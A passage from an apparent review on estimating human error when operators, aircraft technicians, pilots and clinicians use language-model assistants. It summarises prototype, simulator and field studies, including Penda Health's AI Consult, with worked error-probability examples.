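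The type of error also matters, because when an answer omits a step, the operator has no statement to check against a source. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which a model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a substantial number of errors.

Explanations also help only if people read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analyzed 283 people who predicted whether students would drop out, with help from an AI system that was not a language model. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the system had agreed with the person's first choice. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on the system's suggestion when it agreed with them. An explanation is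 therefore unlikely to correct an operator's mistaken diagnosis when the assistant has agreed with it.

None of these experiments varied incentives, so the effect of incentives is hard to judge. Palod and colleagues paid participants for each correct judgment, and participants still often accepted wrong answers, but they had no good way to check them. Operators have much stronger reasons to avoid an error, but during an accident, checking an answer takes time they may need for something else.

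### Checkability as a shaping factor

An analyst shouldn't lower a human error probability just because the assistant explains itself or cites sources. A better shaping factor would be checkability, which is how easily an operator can check the claim that determines the action against evidence from outside the model. An analyst can use the interface and a sample of answers to rate checkability before an event. A recommendation to close valve 14B is highly checkable if the procedure step and the valve's current position appear beside it. It is less checkable if the operator has to open a long document, and least checkable if the only support is the model's own argument.

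Checkability overlaps with ergonomics in SPAR-H, so an analyst should not penalize the same poor display under both factors. Checkability also depends on the time available, because a two-minute check is of little use when the operator has only one minute.

The factor needs separate values for right and wrong advice. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people accepted about three times as many wrong answers when shown an explanation as when shown retrieved passages, but they rejected about eight times as many right answers when shown the passages. Those ratios come from laypeople checking news articles and are too uncertain to use as multipliers for control-room crews. The experiment also counted every rejection of a right answer as an error, but an operator who rejects right advice may do little harm if they then follow the written procedure.

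Apparent citation support, like correctness, varies from answer to answer, so an analyst could use it to divide the wrong-advice branch of the event tree. Reviewers would collect wrong answers from the assistant and estimate what fraction have citations that look convincing. In the dermatology study, half did. Simulator crews could then see wrong answers with and without such citations, as with the sampled answers described earlier.

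## Prototype and simulator studies for nuclear and process-plant operators

Researchers have built several language-model assistants for control rooms, mostly as prototypes connected to a simulator or a small test facility. Evaluations of these assistants can measure the model's output, the interface design, or what operators do with the advice, but nearly all the published work measures only the model's output. An analyst filling in an event tree needs to know both how often the model is wrong and how often operators follow its advice.

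*Improving Reliability of Large Language Models for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics* (Agarwal, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), an early study presented by Idaho National Laboratory, tested a model on five questions about predictive maintenance, with and without retrieval. Software split each answer into small claims and checked whether a reference text supported them. Retrieval raised the share of supported claims from 30% to 71%, and the software agreed with a human evaluator 87% of the time. However, the score covers only the claims an answer makes, so it does not penalize an answer for leaving out a necessary check.

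### A diagnoser that finds the fault and a model that explains it

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system in which PRO-AID finds faults using equations for the plant's physics and GPT-4 explains the results to the operator. The researchers tested the system on a loop that purifies liquid sodium.

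PRO-AID checks for sensor readings that contradict each other. In a heat exchanger, for example, the hot stream should lose as much heat as the cold stream gains. Suppose the two flows are equal and, using invented numbers, the hot stream cools from 300°C to 220°C while the cold stream warms from 150°C to 230°C. Both temperatures change by 80 degrees, so the difference between the two changes, called the residual, is zero. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream appears to cool by only 70 degrees and the residual is 10. A nonzero residual means that either a sensor or the heat exchanger is faulty.

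One residual isn't enough to identify the fault, so PRO-AID calculates several from different sets of readings. For some, it replaces a sensor's reading with a "virtual" value calculated from other measurements. Each fault then produces its own pattern of active and inactive residuals.

For the test, the facility's operators added 10°C to the reading of thermocouple TC 117, at the hot outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, once the differences were too large to be measurement noise, residuals R1, R2, R3, R5 and R6 became active. R3 uses a virtual value in place of the reading from another thermocouple, TC 114, so its activation was evidence against a fault in TC 114. R4 stayed inactive, presumably because it replaces the TC 117 reading in the same way. The pattern matched only a fault in TC 117.

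The system uses GPT-4 after this. A separate program stores the connections between sensors, components, residuals and faults, and selects what to include in GPT-4's input. The operator can then request the diagnosis, ask a question in ordinary language, or have GPT-4 interpret the data from one sensor.

This arrangement removes the need for GPT-4 to invent a fault. It also keeps a mistaken hypothesis in the operator's question from changing the diagnosis, because PRO-AID never receives the question. Engineers can measure PRO-AID's hit rate and false-alarm rate for each fault, as they would for an alarm. PRO-AID can still miss a fault that its equations don't cover, but an analyst knows to check the equations for such gaps.

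However, the separation may not be complete, because Dave and colleagues attribute the diagnosis to PRO-AID in one passage but describe GPT-4 as deducing it from the residuals in another. A plant that adopted the design should display PRO-AID's result directly, so the operator can see whether GPT-4 misreports it.

The explanation also still contains errors. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 answered that they would have triggered different residuals. This is true of any diagnosis PRO-AID makes, and gives the operator nothing to check. Pointing out that R4 was inactive would have been more useful.

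The sensor analysis has a worse problem. For the faulty sensor TC 117, GPT-4 treated a fall in spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's variation is spread across frequencies, as a possible sign of a fault. For the healthy sensor TC 119, it also reported falling spectral entropy, along with readings becoming less consistent, yet concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct because its conclusion was right. But an operator who read the evidence might start to distrust a healthy sensor, and one who had learned to read only the last line would have no protection against a wrong conclusion.

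The demonstration covered one fault, and no operators used the system, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help them. It also stopped at the diagnosis and didn't address how to respond to the fault.

### Assistants and displays for reactor control rooms

In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) left more of the interpretation to the language model. Their facility at Texas A&M University uses three fluid loops and electric heaters to imitate a small reactor. GPT-4o receives the current sensor readings, the facility's temperature limits, and a forecast from a digital twin, a simulation matched to the real equipment.

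The evaluation centers on one exchange, in which a user asked about increasing the electrical output of an idle facility, then at about 26°C, to 1.89 kW. GPT-4o cited the temperature limits correctly and recommended moving the control rod gradually. But it also treated the forecast for the higher power as the facility's expected current state. It therefore attributed the cool primary loop to insufficient heat generation and the cool secondary loop to inadequate heat transfer. An idle facility is supposed to be cool, so an operator who believed this explanation could have searched for a nonexistent heat-exchanger fault.

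Lim and colleagues are more positive about the exchange. They credit GPT-4o with detailed instructions, such as moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second holds, but the answer they print contains no such steps. They also report that it flagged anomalies they had injected, such as negative flow rates, but they give no success rate. The forecast put the necessary heating power at 5.33 kW instead of 5.00 kW, and GPT-4o repeated this error, which it could not have detected from its input. No operators took part in the evaluation.

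The layout of the display can make such errors easier or harder to catch. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper for PSAM 18, Cho and Lee (2026) designed a screen for presenting diagnoses from AI models, based partly on ATHEANA's account of how operators notice and assess an abnormal situation. The screen shows the most likely abnormal state, the number of the matching procedure, and the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). The operator can also open a list of other possible diagnoses with confidence levels, see which plant systems contributed most to the diagnosis, and check which of the procedure's entry conditions are met. Selecting an item brings up the relevant readings and trends.

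The operator can compare a diagnosis with plant readings and the written procedure on one screen, which should make it easy to check. Two design choices may still cause trouble. First, the other diagnoses appear only after a click, and the pilot by Zheng and colleagues suggests that many people won't click. Showing the whole list immediately might not work either, because the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues often followed a wrong first item. Second, the screen shows signal checks only when it has detected a faulty signal, so a blank space could mean that the signals are healthy or that the system has missed a fault.

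Cho and Lee designed only the interface, which involves no language model, and plan to test it with operators later.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds human reliability analysis into the assistant. One component matches the steps of a procedure to controls on the operator's screen. A second simulates the operator's thinking to predict how long the steps will take, and a third uses a language model to estimate the probability of a cognitive error. The second and third provide versions of Pt and Pc, the two parts of a human error probability (HEP) in IDHEAS-ECA, and a "safety gate" combines them. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the system can only suggest actions, which the operator has to approve.

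The gate has two weaknesses. First, its inputs describe the operator and the task but don't include the probability that the assistant's suggestion is wrong, so the estimated risk could be low even when an alert operator with plenty of time receives bad advice. Second, when the estimated risk is high, the gate relies on the operator's approval even though it has just estimated that the operator is likely to make a mistake.

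Xiao and colleagues ran their evaluation on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, with graduate students in nuclear science rather than licensed operators. They report recruiting three students but later mention six participants. Each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes and the total was about three hours, which fits six people better than three. The students carried out shutdown procedures while software recorded their screens and cursor movements. To test a model of the operator, the researchers compared these records with the predicted times, and they report close agreement. None of the results show a participant receiving advice from the assistant, so the study did not test how operators respond to one.

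### Checks between a proposed action and the plant

Researchers working on chemical plants have applied a language model's proposals to a simulated plant with no operator in between. These studies show how many bad proposals software can stop, but not whether people would follow the proposals. This filtering would lower the rate of wrong advice if an operator later received the remaining proposals.

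Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used one language-model agent to plan a recovery from a fault and another to choose the commands. Both agents received information about the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. Before any command took effect, software tried it in a simulation that included the fault and checked the result against operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which are automatic protections that block unsafe operations. If the software rejected a proposal, it sent the agents the reason. After a set number of rejections, a conventional safety routine took over.

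The researchers ran each fault ten times with each model.

| Simulated plant | Faults | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | 5 | 50 of 50 runs succeeded | 41 of 50 |
| Stirred reactor | 3 | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Vyas and colleagues give the mixing-tank totals as 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but these appear to include ten runs without a fault. In the reactor runs, a failure meant that the safety routine had to take over, not that the plant was damaged.

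GPT-4o-mini activated every required pump and valve in the mixing plant, but it also made errors of commission by activating devices that should have stayed off. When a pump was degraded, these made up 71 of the 184 devices the model activated.

Rejecting a proposal helped only if the model could then find a better one. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections but succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded without correction in four runs and failed in the other six, even though the software kept rejecting its proposals and explaining why. Those failures resemble those of the consistent assistant in the earlier example, whose errors persist when someone asks again.

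The agents also had an easier task than an operator would, because the monitoring system identified the fault for them. The simulation could test a proposal only against faults that engineers had already modeled.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) set a harder test, using a simulated plant with a reactor, a distillation column, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. Each of the 20 scenarios had one to three faults, and 18 ended in a plant stop if nobody intervened. The language model received a ranked list of possible faults, but the top-ranked fault was sometimes wrong. The model could change setpoints, reduce production, start spare pumps or operate auxiliary equipment, but couldn't bypass the interlocks.

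They compared five ways of checking the model's proposals:

- No check beyond confirming that the plant could accept the command.
- A judge, which was a second call to the same language model.
- A digital twin, which simulated the next 30 minutes with and without the action.
- Rules that required evidence from a trusted record, a named hazard, proper authority and the prescribed procedure steps.
- The same rules followed by a 30-minute simulation.

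Under the rules, the model couldn't cite its own diagnosis as evidence. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a plant stop.

| Model | No check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
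| Mistral 7B, deciding at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding at new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Even without a check, every model prevented some of the 18 stops. The checks made a clear difference in only two rows, and each scenario ran only once per configuration, so differences of one or two stops could easily be chance. The judge had the worst result in both of those rows. It was the same model that made the proposals, so it may have shared some of its mistakes, much like a colleague who has consulted the same assistant.

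The rules helped Llama 3.2 3B most, perhaps by getting it to act rather than by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing when it had no check, but with the rules it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes. The form it had to complete, or the feedback after a rejection, may have prompted it to start the pump. If so, the rules mainly reduced omission errors, though Vyas and Mercangöz point out that their experiment can't separate these effects.

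In a scenario with a leaking tank, GPT-5 nano's unchecked proposal lowered the tank's target level, so the control system withdrew liquid even faster. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened. With the digital twin, the system instead reduced production and changed a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the tank until the leak ended. In a separate test with extra plant information, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still made a similar mistake in several trials.

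Rules alone can't reliably catch an error like this, because an action can be properly authorized and documented and still drain a tank. A simulation can catch it, but this digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and a twin of a real plant would have errors.

The researchers also paused the plant while the model and the checks ran. On their hardware, Mistral 7B with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the fault, so a decision that slow, plus the time to detect the fault, would probably have come too late. In an HRA, a slow check could make a wrong action less likely but a late one more likely.

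### Operator data from an alarm-response experiment

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested people with a decision-support system that they don't describe as using a language model. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, along with some staff who knew the process. They responded to three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 participants.

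The four groups had increasing levels of support. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had on-screen procedures as well. The fourth added AI support that detected the fault early, warned of its consequences, and gave a shortened set of recovery steps for the current situation. The table compares the fourth group with the third.

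| Measure | Pressure control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Temperature control failure with many alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Recovery time | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Procedures opened | Fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

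AI support made people faster in the two easier scenarios but had no detectable effect on errors in any scenario. A real effect could have gone unnoticed because each of these groups had only 21 people. Even a fall from six failures to two would not have been statistically significant. In an HRA, the results could support a lower probability of acting too late, but not of acting wrongly.

Alarm filtering was the only support that significantly reduced errors, in the scenario with many alarms (p = 0.034). This was one of 31 tests comparing the first two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two results that strong. The benefit is plausible, but the result needs to be replicated.

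In the first scenario, people with AI support opened fewer procedures, a drop that may matter more for language models. Consulting the procedures less is efficient if the shortened steps are right, but it would also have made people less likely to notice if the steps were wrong or incomplete. Amazu and colleagues did not include a group given wrong advice, so their experiment can't show how many people would have caught the error.

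None of the nuclear and process-plant studies here, the latest of which date from 2026, gave an operator wrong advice from a language model and recorded how the operator responded. An analyst can take rough rates of wrong proposals from the simulated-plant studies, but has to take the rate at which people follow wrong proposals from studies in medicine or studies of laypeople.

The leaking tank would be a good case for a first experiment. A model made the mistake of proposing a lower target level without prompting, and the simulator shows the consequences. Researchers could show the proposal to some licensed operators and not to others, as in the Spanish trial with family doctors.

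## Studies of assistants for pilots and aircraft maintenance technicians

An aircraft technician who overtightens a fitting may see nothing wrong, and the fitting may crack in flight weeks later. Someone may notice a control-room operator's mistake sooner, since the level in a tank drained by accident falls within minutes. Researchers have tested assistants for technicians mostly on written questions, and assistants for pilots with a few licensed pilots in simulators.

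### Errors that stay hidden until the part is needed

Most of the failure events considered so far, such as a crew failing to start feedwater in time, happen after something has gone wrong. A maintenance error usually happens before whatever starts the accident, and analysts then call it a pre-initiator event. One example is a technician returning an aircraft to service with a damaged oil fitting. The closed suction valve in the earlier pump example was another.

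The HEP is then a probability per job, and the risk also depends on how long the fault stays hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians service a backup pump once a year and leave it disabled in one job out of 1,000. If nothing reveals the error before the next service, the chance that the pump is disabled on any given day is 0.001. A monthly test that always finds the error cuts this chance to about 0.00008 without changing the HEP.

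Hidden errors can also defeat redundancy. If an assistant gives a technician the same wrong answer for both engines of an aircraft, the technician may damage both.

However, technicians usually have more time than a control-room crew to check an assistant's answer, and they have an approved source to check it against. The US rule on maintenance work, eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, requires them to follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so an assistant's answer alone is not an acceptable basis for the work.

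These safeguards work only if technicians read the manual. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which technicians did not read it fully, because they trusted their own experience or found it hard to search. According to one study, a technician who followed every step as written would be very unlikely to finish on schedule. Work on one electrical connector in an Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents.

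### An assistant for the Cessna 172 manual

Ha and colleagues built an assistant to reduce this searching. It covers the 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft. The software treats each page as a picture, so it can find drawings and tables as well as text. It converts each token of the question into a vector q_i and each patch of the page into a vector p_j, then scores the page by finding the best patch for every token:

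score = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

GPT-4.1 receives the five highest-scoring pages and writes an answer. The whole process took about 17 seconds per question.

The researchers tested the search on 400 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from the manual.

| Type of question | Relevant pages found with one result | Relevant pages found with five results |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5% | 95.0% |
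| Diagrams | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 100% |

Finding the page doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For 100 of the questions, the researchers compared the assistant's wording with a reference answer and found an average similarity of 87%. Like the earlier similarity scores, this is not an accuracy rate, since a correct answer about the torque for a steel tube fitting (450 to 500 inch-pounds) scored 86.6%. The study therefore provides no rate of wrong advice that could be used in an event tree.

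Two certified technicians and two maintenance researchers checked the questions and reference answers, but no technician used the assistant on a job. The study also didn't measure whether the assistant saves time compared with an ordinary search.

In one failure, the assistant was asked how to remove a radio antenna. It found a drawing of the antenna but missed the preceding page, which contained the procedure. GPT-4.1 then wrote its own procedure from the drawing. It left out the first step, turning off the master switch, and put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws. In the manual, the screws come out first, and the technician then pulls the antenna away to disconnect the cable. A technician would probably notice the wrong order when reaching for the connector, but nothing about the job would reveal the missing step, because the screws come out just as easily with the power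 on.

The assistant also missed a caution about installing an avionics unit, even when asked for it directly. The procedure started on page 333 of the file, and the caution was on page 336, after two figures. The search scores each page separately, so it didn't link the caution to the procedure. A technician who asked only how to install the unit would have had no reason to suspect that a caution existed.

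The copy of the manual dates from July 2007. Since the rule requires the current manual, a workshop would have to load each new revision into the system.

### Adding a list of tools

*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), a follow-up study on a Lycoming aircraft engine, added a list of the tools for each task. The manual doesn't specify ordinary hand tools, so the researchers looked up the size and type of each fastener in the parts catalog and built a table of the tools that fit. The language model writes the procedure, but the tools come from the table, which an engineer can check in advance.

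They tried eight questions, and the tool lists were complete for six. The other two were incomplete because the software had matched the answer to one task instead of a whole chapter section. One of these lists lacked two special tools. The technician might only have to walk to the tool store, but the omission could also lead someone to improvise. Section 43.13 requires the equipment the manufacturer recommends or an acceptable equivalent.

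In the most worrying of the six successes, the assistant gave a complete list of hand tools for removing a cylinder but only part of the procedure, which continued on a page it hadn't retrieved. The complete list could easily make the procedure look complete too.

### A torque value for the wrong variant

In an invented example, a technician asks an assistant for the torque on an oil-line fitting. The fitting on this aircraft is aluminum and takes 250 to 300 inch-pounds, but the assistant gives 450 to 500, the correct range for a steel fitting on another variant. If the technician uses that range, they make a commission error that may stay hidden until the fitting cracks.

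The torque wrench is no protection, because it only confirms that the technician applied the chosen value. Other checks could catch the error:

| Check | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Software searches only the pages for this aircraft | An accurate record of the variant and its modifications, and pages labeled by variant |
| The technician opens the cited page | A citation, time to read it, and a heading that names the variant |
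| The technician notices an unusual value | Experience with this variant (experience with the other makes the value look normal) |
| A second person inspects the work | Looking up the value in the manual, not asking the same assistant or reading it off the work record |
| Leak test | A fault that shows immediately, whereas an overtightened fitting may pass |
| Later routine inspection | A visible crack, and an inspection before the fitting fails |

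Even without an assistant, technicians can find it hard to tell which entry in a parts catalog applies to an aircraft. *CALLBACK*, the incident-report bulletin of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, describes a technician who had to research confusing language in a catalog when substituting one part for another.

As with quotations, checking whether an answer agrees with its source would miss this error. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* reports an average fidelity score of 0.83 for an assistant using FAA maintenance documents, meaning that most answers were supported by the retrieved text.

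To estimate the HEP, suppose that the assistant gives the other variant's value in 2% of its answers. The technician fails to notice in 40% of those cases, a second inspector misses the error in 20%, and the leak test misses it in 90%:

0.02 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.00144

If the inspector asks the same assistant and gets the same wrong value, the inspection misses the error and the result is 0.0072, five times higher. A workshop could prevent this by having the inspector start from the manual. If the fitting were too loose instead of too tight, the leak test would probably be a much better check. An analyst therefore needs to know the direction of the error as well as its frequency.

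### A benchmark of maintenance knowledge

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of what models know about civil aviation maintenance. Its seven kinds of task include translation, identifying which aircraft system has a fault, and 7,969 multiple-choice questions. A version of Qwen3-235B did best on the multiple-choice questions, answering 68.9% correctly. It scored 82.5% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 but only 54.4% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. An overall score could therefore mislead a workshop that services less common aircraft.

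The same model scored 62.9% at judging whether a fault description matched an entry in the fault manual. Zhang and colleagues built this dataset with three false pairs for every true one, so a model that rejected every pair would score 75%. Only five of the 13 models scored above 75%.

Like other accuracy scores, the multiple-choice results count harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. The questions also list the possible answers. On 202 questions that required a written answer, the best score was only 61.9%.

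The task closest to real troubleshooting used 50 fault histories, and the models had to suggest likely causes at each stage. In one history, a weather radar showed storms in clear skies. Technicians replaced the control panel, transceiver, antenna and drive unit, but the radar kept failing. They then moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault moved with it. The sample prompt for this case lets a model list up to five causes, but a technician has to choose which one to test first. Each wrong choice may mean another flight with the fault.

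All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. No technicians took part as users.

### Technicians' trust and regulators' guidance

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, surveyed 102 people in the industry between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third were technicians and another third managers. Only 37% trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, while 42% were neutral. The survey's examples of AI included engine diagnostics and predictive maintenance, so the answers may not apply to language-model assistants.

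Miller and colleagues consider this level of trust too low, but the survey didn't compare trust with any system's accuracy, so it can't establish that. Of the respondents, 96% thought it at least somewhat important to be able to override AI and stay involved, yet 29% would trust an AI agent to decide without them. At least a quarter must therefore have given both answers, so wanting an override is weak evidence that someone will use it.

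Regulators have so far mostly fitted AI into existing duties. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority did so in *AI Considerations* (2026), a set of slides for design organizations. The authority calls for control over where data comes from, independent verification by qualified people, and points at which a human decides. These principles would also suit a maintenance assistant, but the slides don't cover a technician asking a language model for a torque value.

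The prospect of faster manual searches already gives workshops a strong reason to use such tools. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* describes a system from the company webAI that searches about 34,000 pages of approved manuals. The time saving in the headline is webAI's figure for a single engine change, and it doesn't include an error rate. Some of the searching that the system replaces may have been useful, because a technician who leafs through a procedure can come across a caution on the next page.

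### More errors with guidance than with a checklist

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that adjusts its guidance to a pilot's mental workload. Eight licensed pilots, only one of whom flew Black Hawk helicopters, performed nine procedures from a Black Hawk pre-flight checklist in virtual reality. Sensors on the forehead measured changes in blood oxygen, and software used these changes to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

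Each pilot worked under three conditions:

- The checklist alone, with an alert after an error.
- Random guidance, in which the software chose at random between text, speech and a ghostly hand pointing at the control.
- Adaptive guidance, in which a small language model, Phi-3, chose the format and the amount of detail from the workload readings.

In both guided conditions, help appeared when a pilot had made no progress for ten seconds.

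| Measure | Checklist alone compared with adaptive | Random compared with adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 36% fewer with the checklist alone | No significant difference |
| Optimal working memory | More often with adaptive | More often with adaptive |
| Optimal attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Optimal perception | More often with adaptive | More often with random |
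| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times with adaptive guidance, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 and 0.40). The workload results look much stronger (p < 0.001), but they come from a classifier that updated ten times a second from overlapping ten-second windows. If the analysis counted each reading separately, it probably overstated the certainty of results from only eight pilots.

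The most important result for an HRA is that pilots made more errors with guidance than without it. The guidance was based on fixed instructions for the correct next step, so the experiment mainly concerns the right-advice branch of the event tree, where analysts might expect advice to lower the error rate. Pilots made about as many errors with random guidance as with adaptive guidance, which suggests that receiving guidance caused the problem, rather than Phi-3's choices.

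Wen and colleagues suspect that pilots became complacent when using the adaptive system. One pilot complained that the checklist was slow because it required constant checking, but this checking may explain why pilots made fewer errors with it. The pilots still generally liked the adaptive system. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had so few pilots, most of them new to the helicopter.

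### Advice during a simulated emergency

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is closer to an assistant that a pilot would consult in flight. It connects GPT-4o to a flight simulator of an Airbus A320neo. The model receives live flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, the weather, and details of nearby airports, along with ten relevant passages from manuals and other documents. A pilot can ask it questions, but a master warning or caution also triggers advice automatically. The pilot may therefore see the advice before forming an opinion, which makes it hard to apply the safeguard of recording one's own assessment first.

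Three professional pilots each flew two scenarios. In the first, the fuel levels in the two wings became unequal during a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the pilot could land. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT advised the pilot to continue the approach, because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air longer.

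Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, but they reported no times and didn't measure errors or workload. Acting quickly on advice helps only when the advice is right. If LeRAAT had recommended transferring fuel, as it might for a simple imbalance, a pilot who complied quickly might have lost more fuel through the leak.

All three pilots valued LeRAAT's help with choosing an airport and wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. They also suggested giving it more information about runway directions and NOTAMs, the official notices of temporary hazards and closures. Without those notices, LeRAAT could recommend an airport whose only suitable runway was closed, and the pilot might not have time to check.

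## Field trials, deployments and interviews with users

Unlike a simulator session with a few pilots, field studies can show what happens when people consult an assistant every day at work. The most extensive evidence of that kind comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised internship.

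### Two studies of one assistant

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and runs inside the software where clinicians write their notes. Whenever a clinician moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

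*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw alerts from AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. Four days after that study period ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began enrolling patients in a randomized trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They call the earlier tool "almost identical" to theirs. Both studies tested version 2 of AI Consult, though not necessarily with the same release of GPT-4o or the same prompt.

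| | 2025 study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the assistant, 2.0% without (not significant) |
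| Promotion of the assistant | Coaching and individual scores | No added incentives |

(The first visit count is the paper's headline figure. Its two groups add up to 39,579.)

In the 2025 study, 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The published reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are not human error probabilities in the sense used in risk models, because the physicians were grading quality and their list of treatment failures included leaving out patient education. The physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error.

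The physicians saw only the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with the assistant were writing longer ones (about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others), so part of the improvement may be in the record-keeping rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The trial measured treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but adjusting for clinic and clinician made it lower, probably because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Reviewers again rated the notes written with the assistant as better, including the diagnoses and treatment plans.

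These results are compatible. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. A 13% fall, like the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, would have lowered the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%, too small a change for a trial of this size to detect. Penda has only slightly more than 100 clinical officers, so many must have been in both studies. Some of the trial's control group had probably used the assistant a few weeks before and may have kept what they learned from it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but didn't fall among the others.

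### How clinicians responded to red alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software also ran in the comparison group with its alerts hidden, which showed how many visits would have ended that way without alerts. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the pop-ups alone changed little. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues' rates. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40% for the comparison group.

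This measure is convenient because nobody has to read the advice to calculate it. However, the model receives only the notes, so a clinician can clear a red alert by adding to them without changing the treatment.

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians read 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The table shows how clinicians responded. Its last column is calculated from the counts in the paper's flow diagram.

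| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel considered the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

Clinicians rejected advice without good reason 214 times but fully followed advice against the panel's judgment only 15 times, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. The most common response was to follow part of the advice, which an event tree with branches only for following and overriding cannot represent. An analyst would have to decide whether the clinician had acted on the part that mattered.

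The advice was wrong in only 42 of the sampled alerts. Even with a full record of how clinicians responded to them, the margin of error on the share who followed the advice would be about 15 percentage points.

### What the color adds to the text

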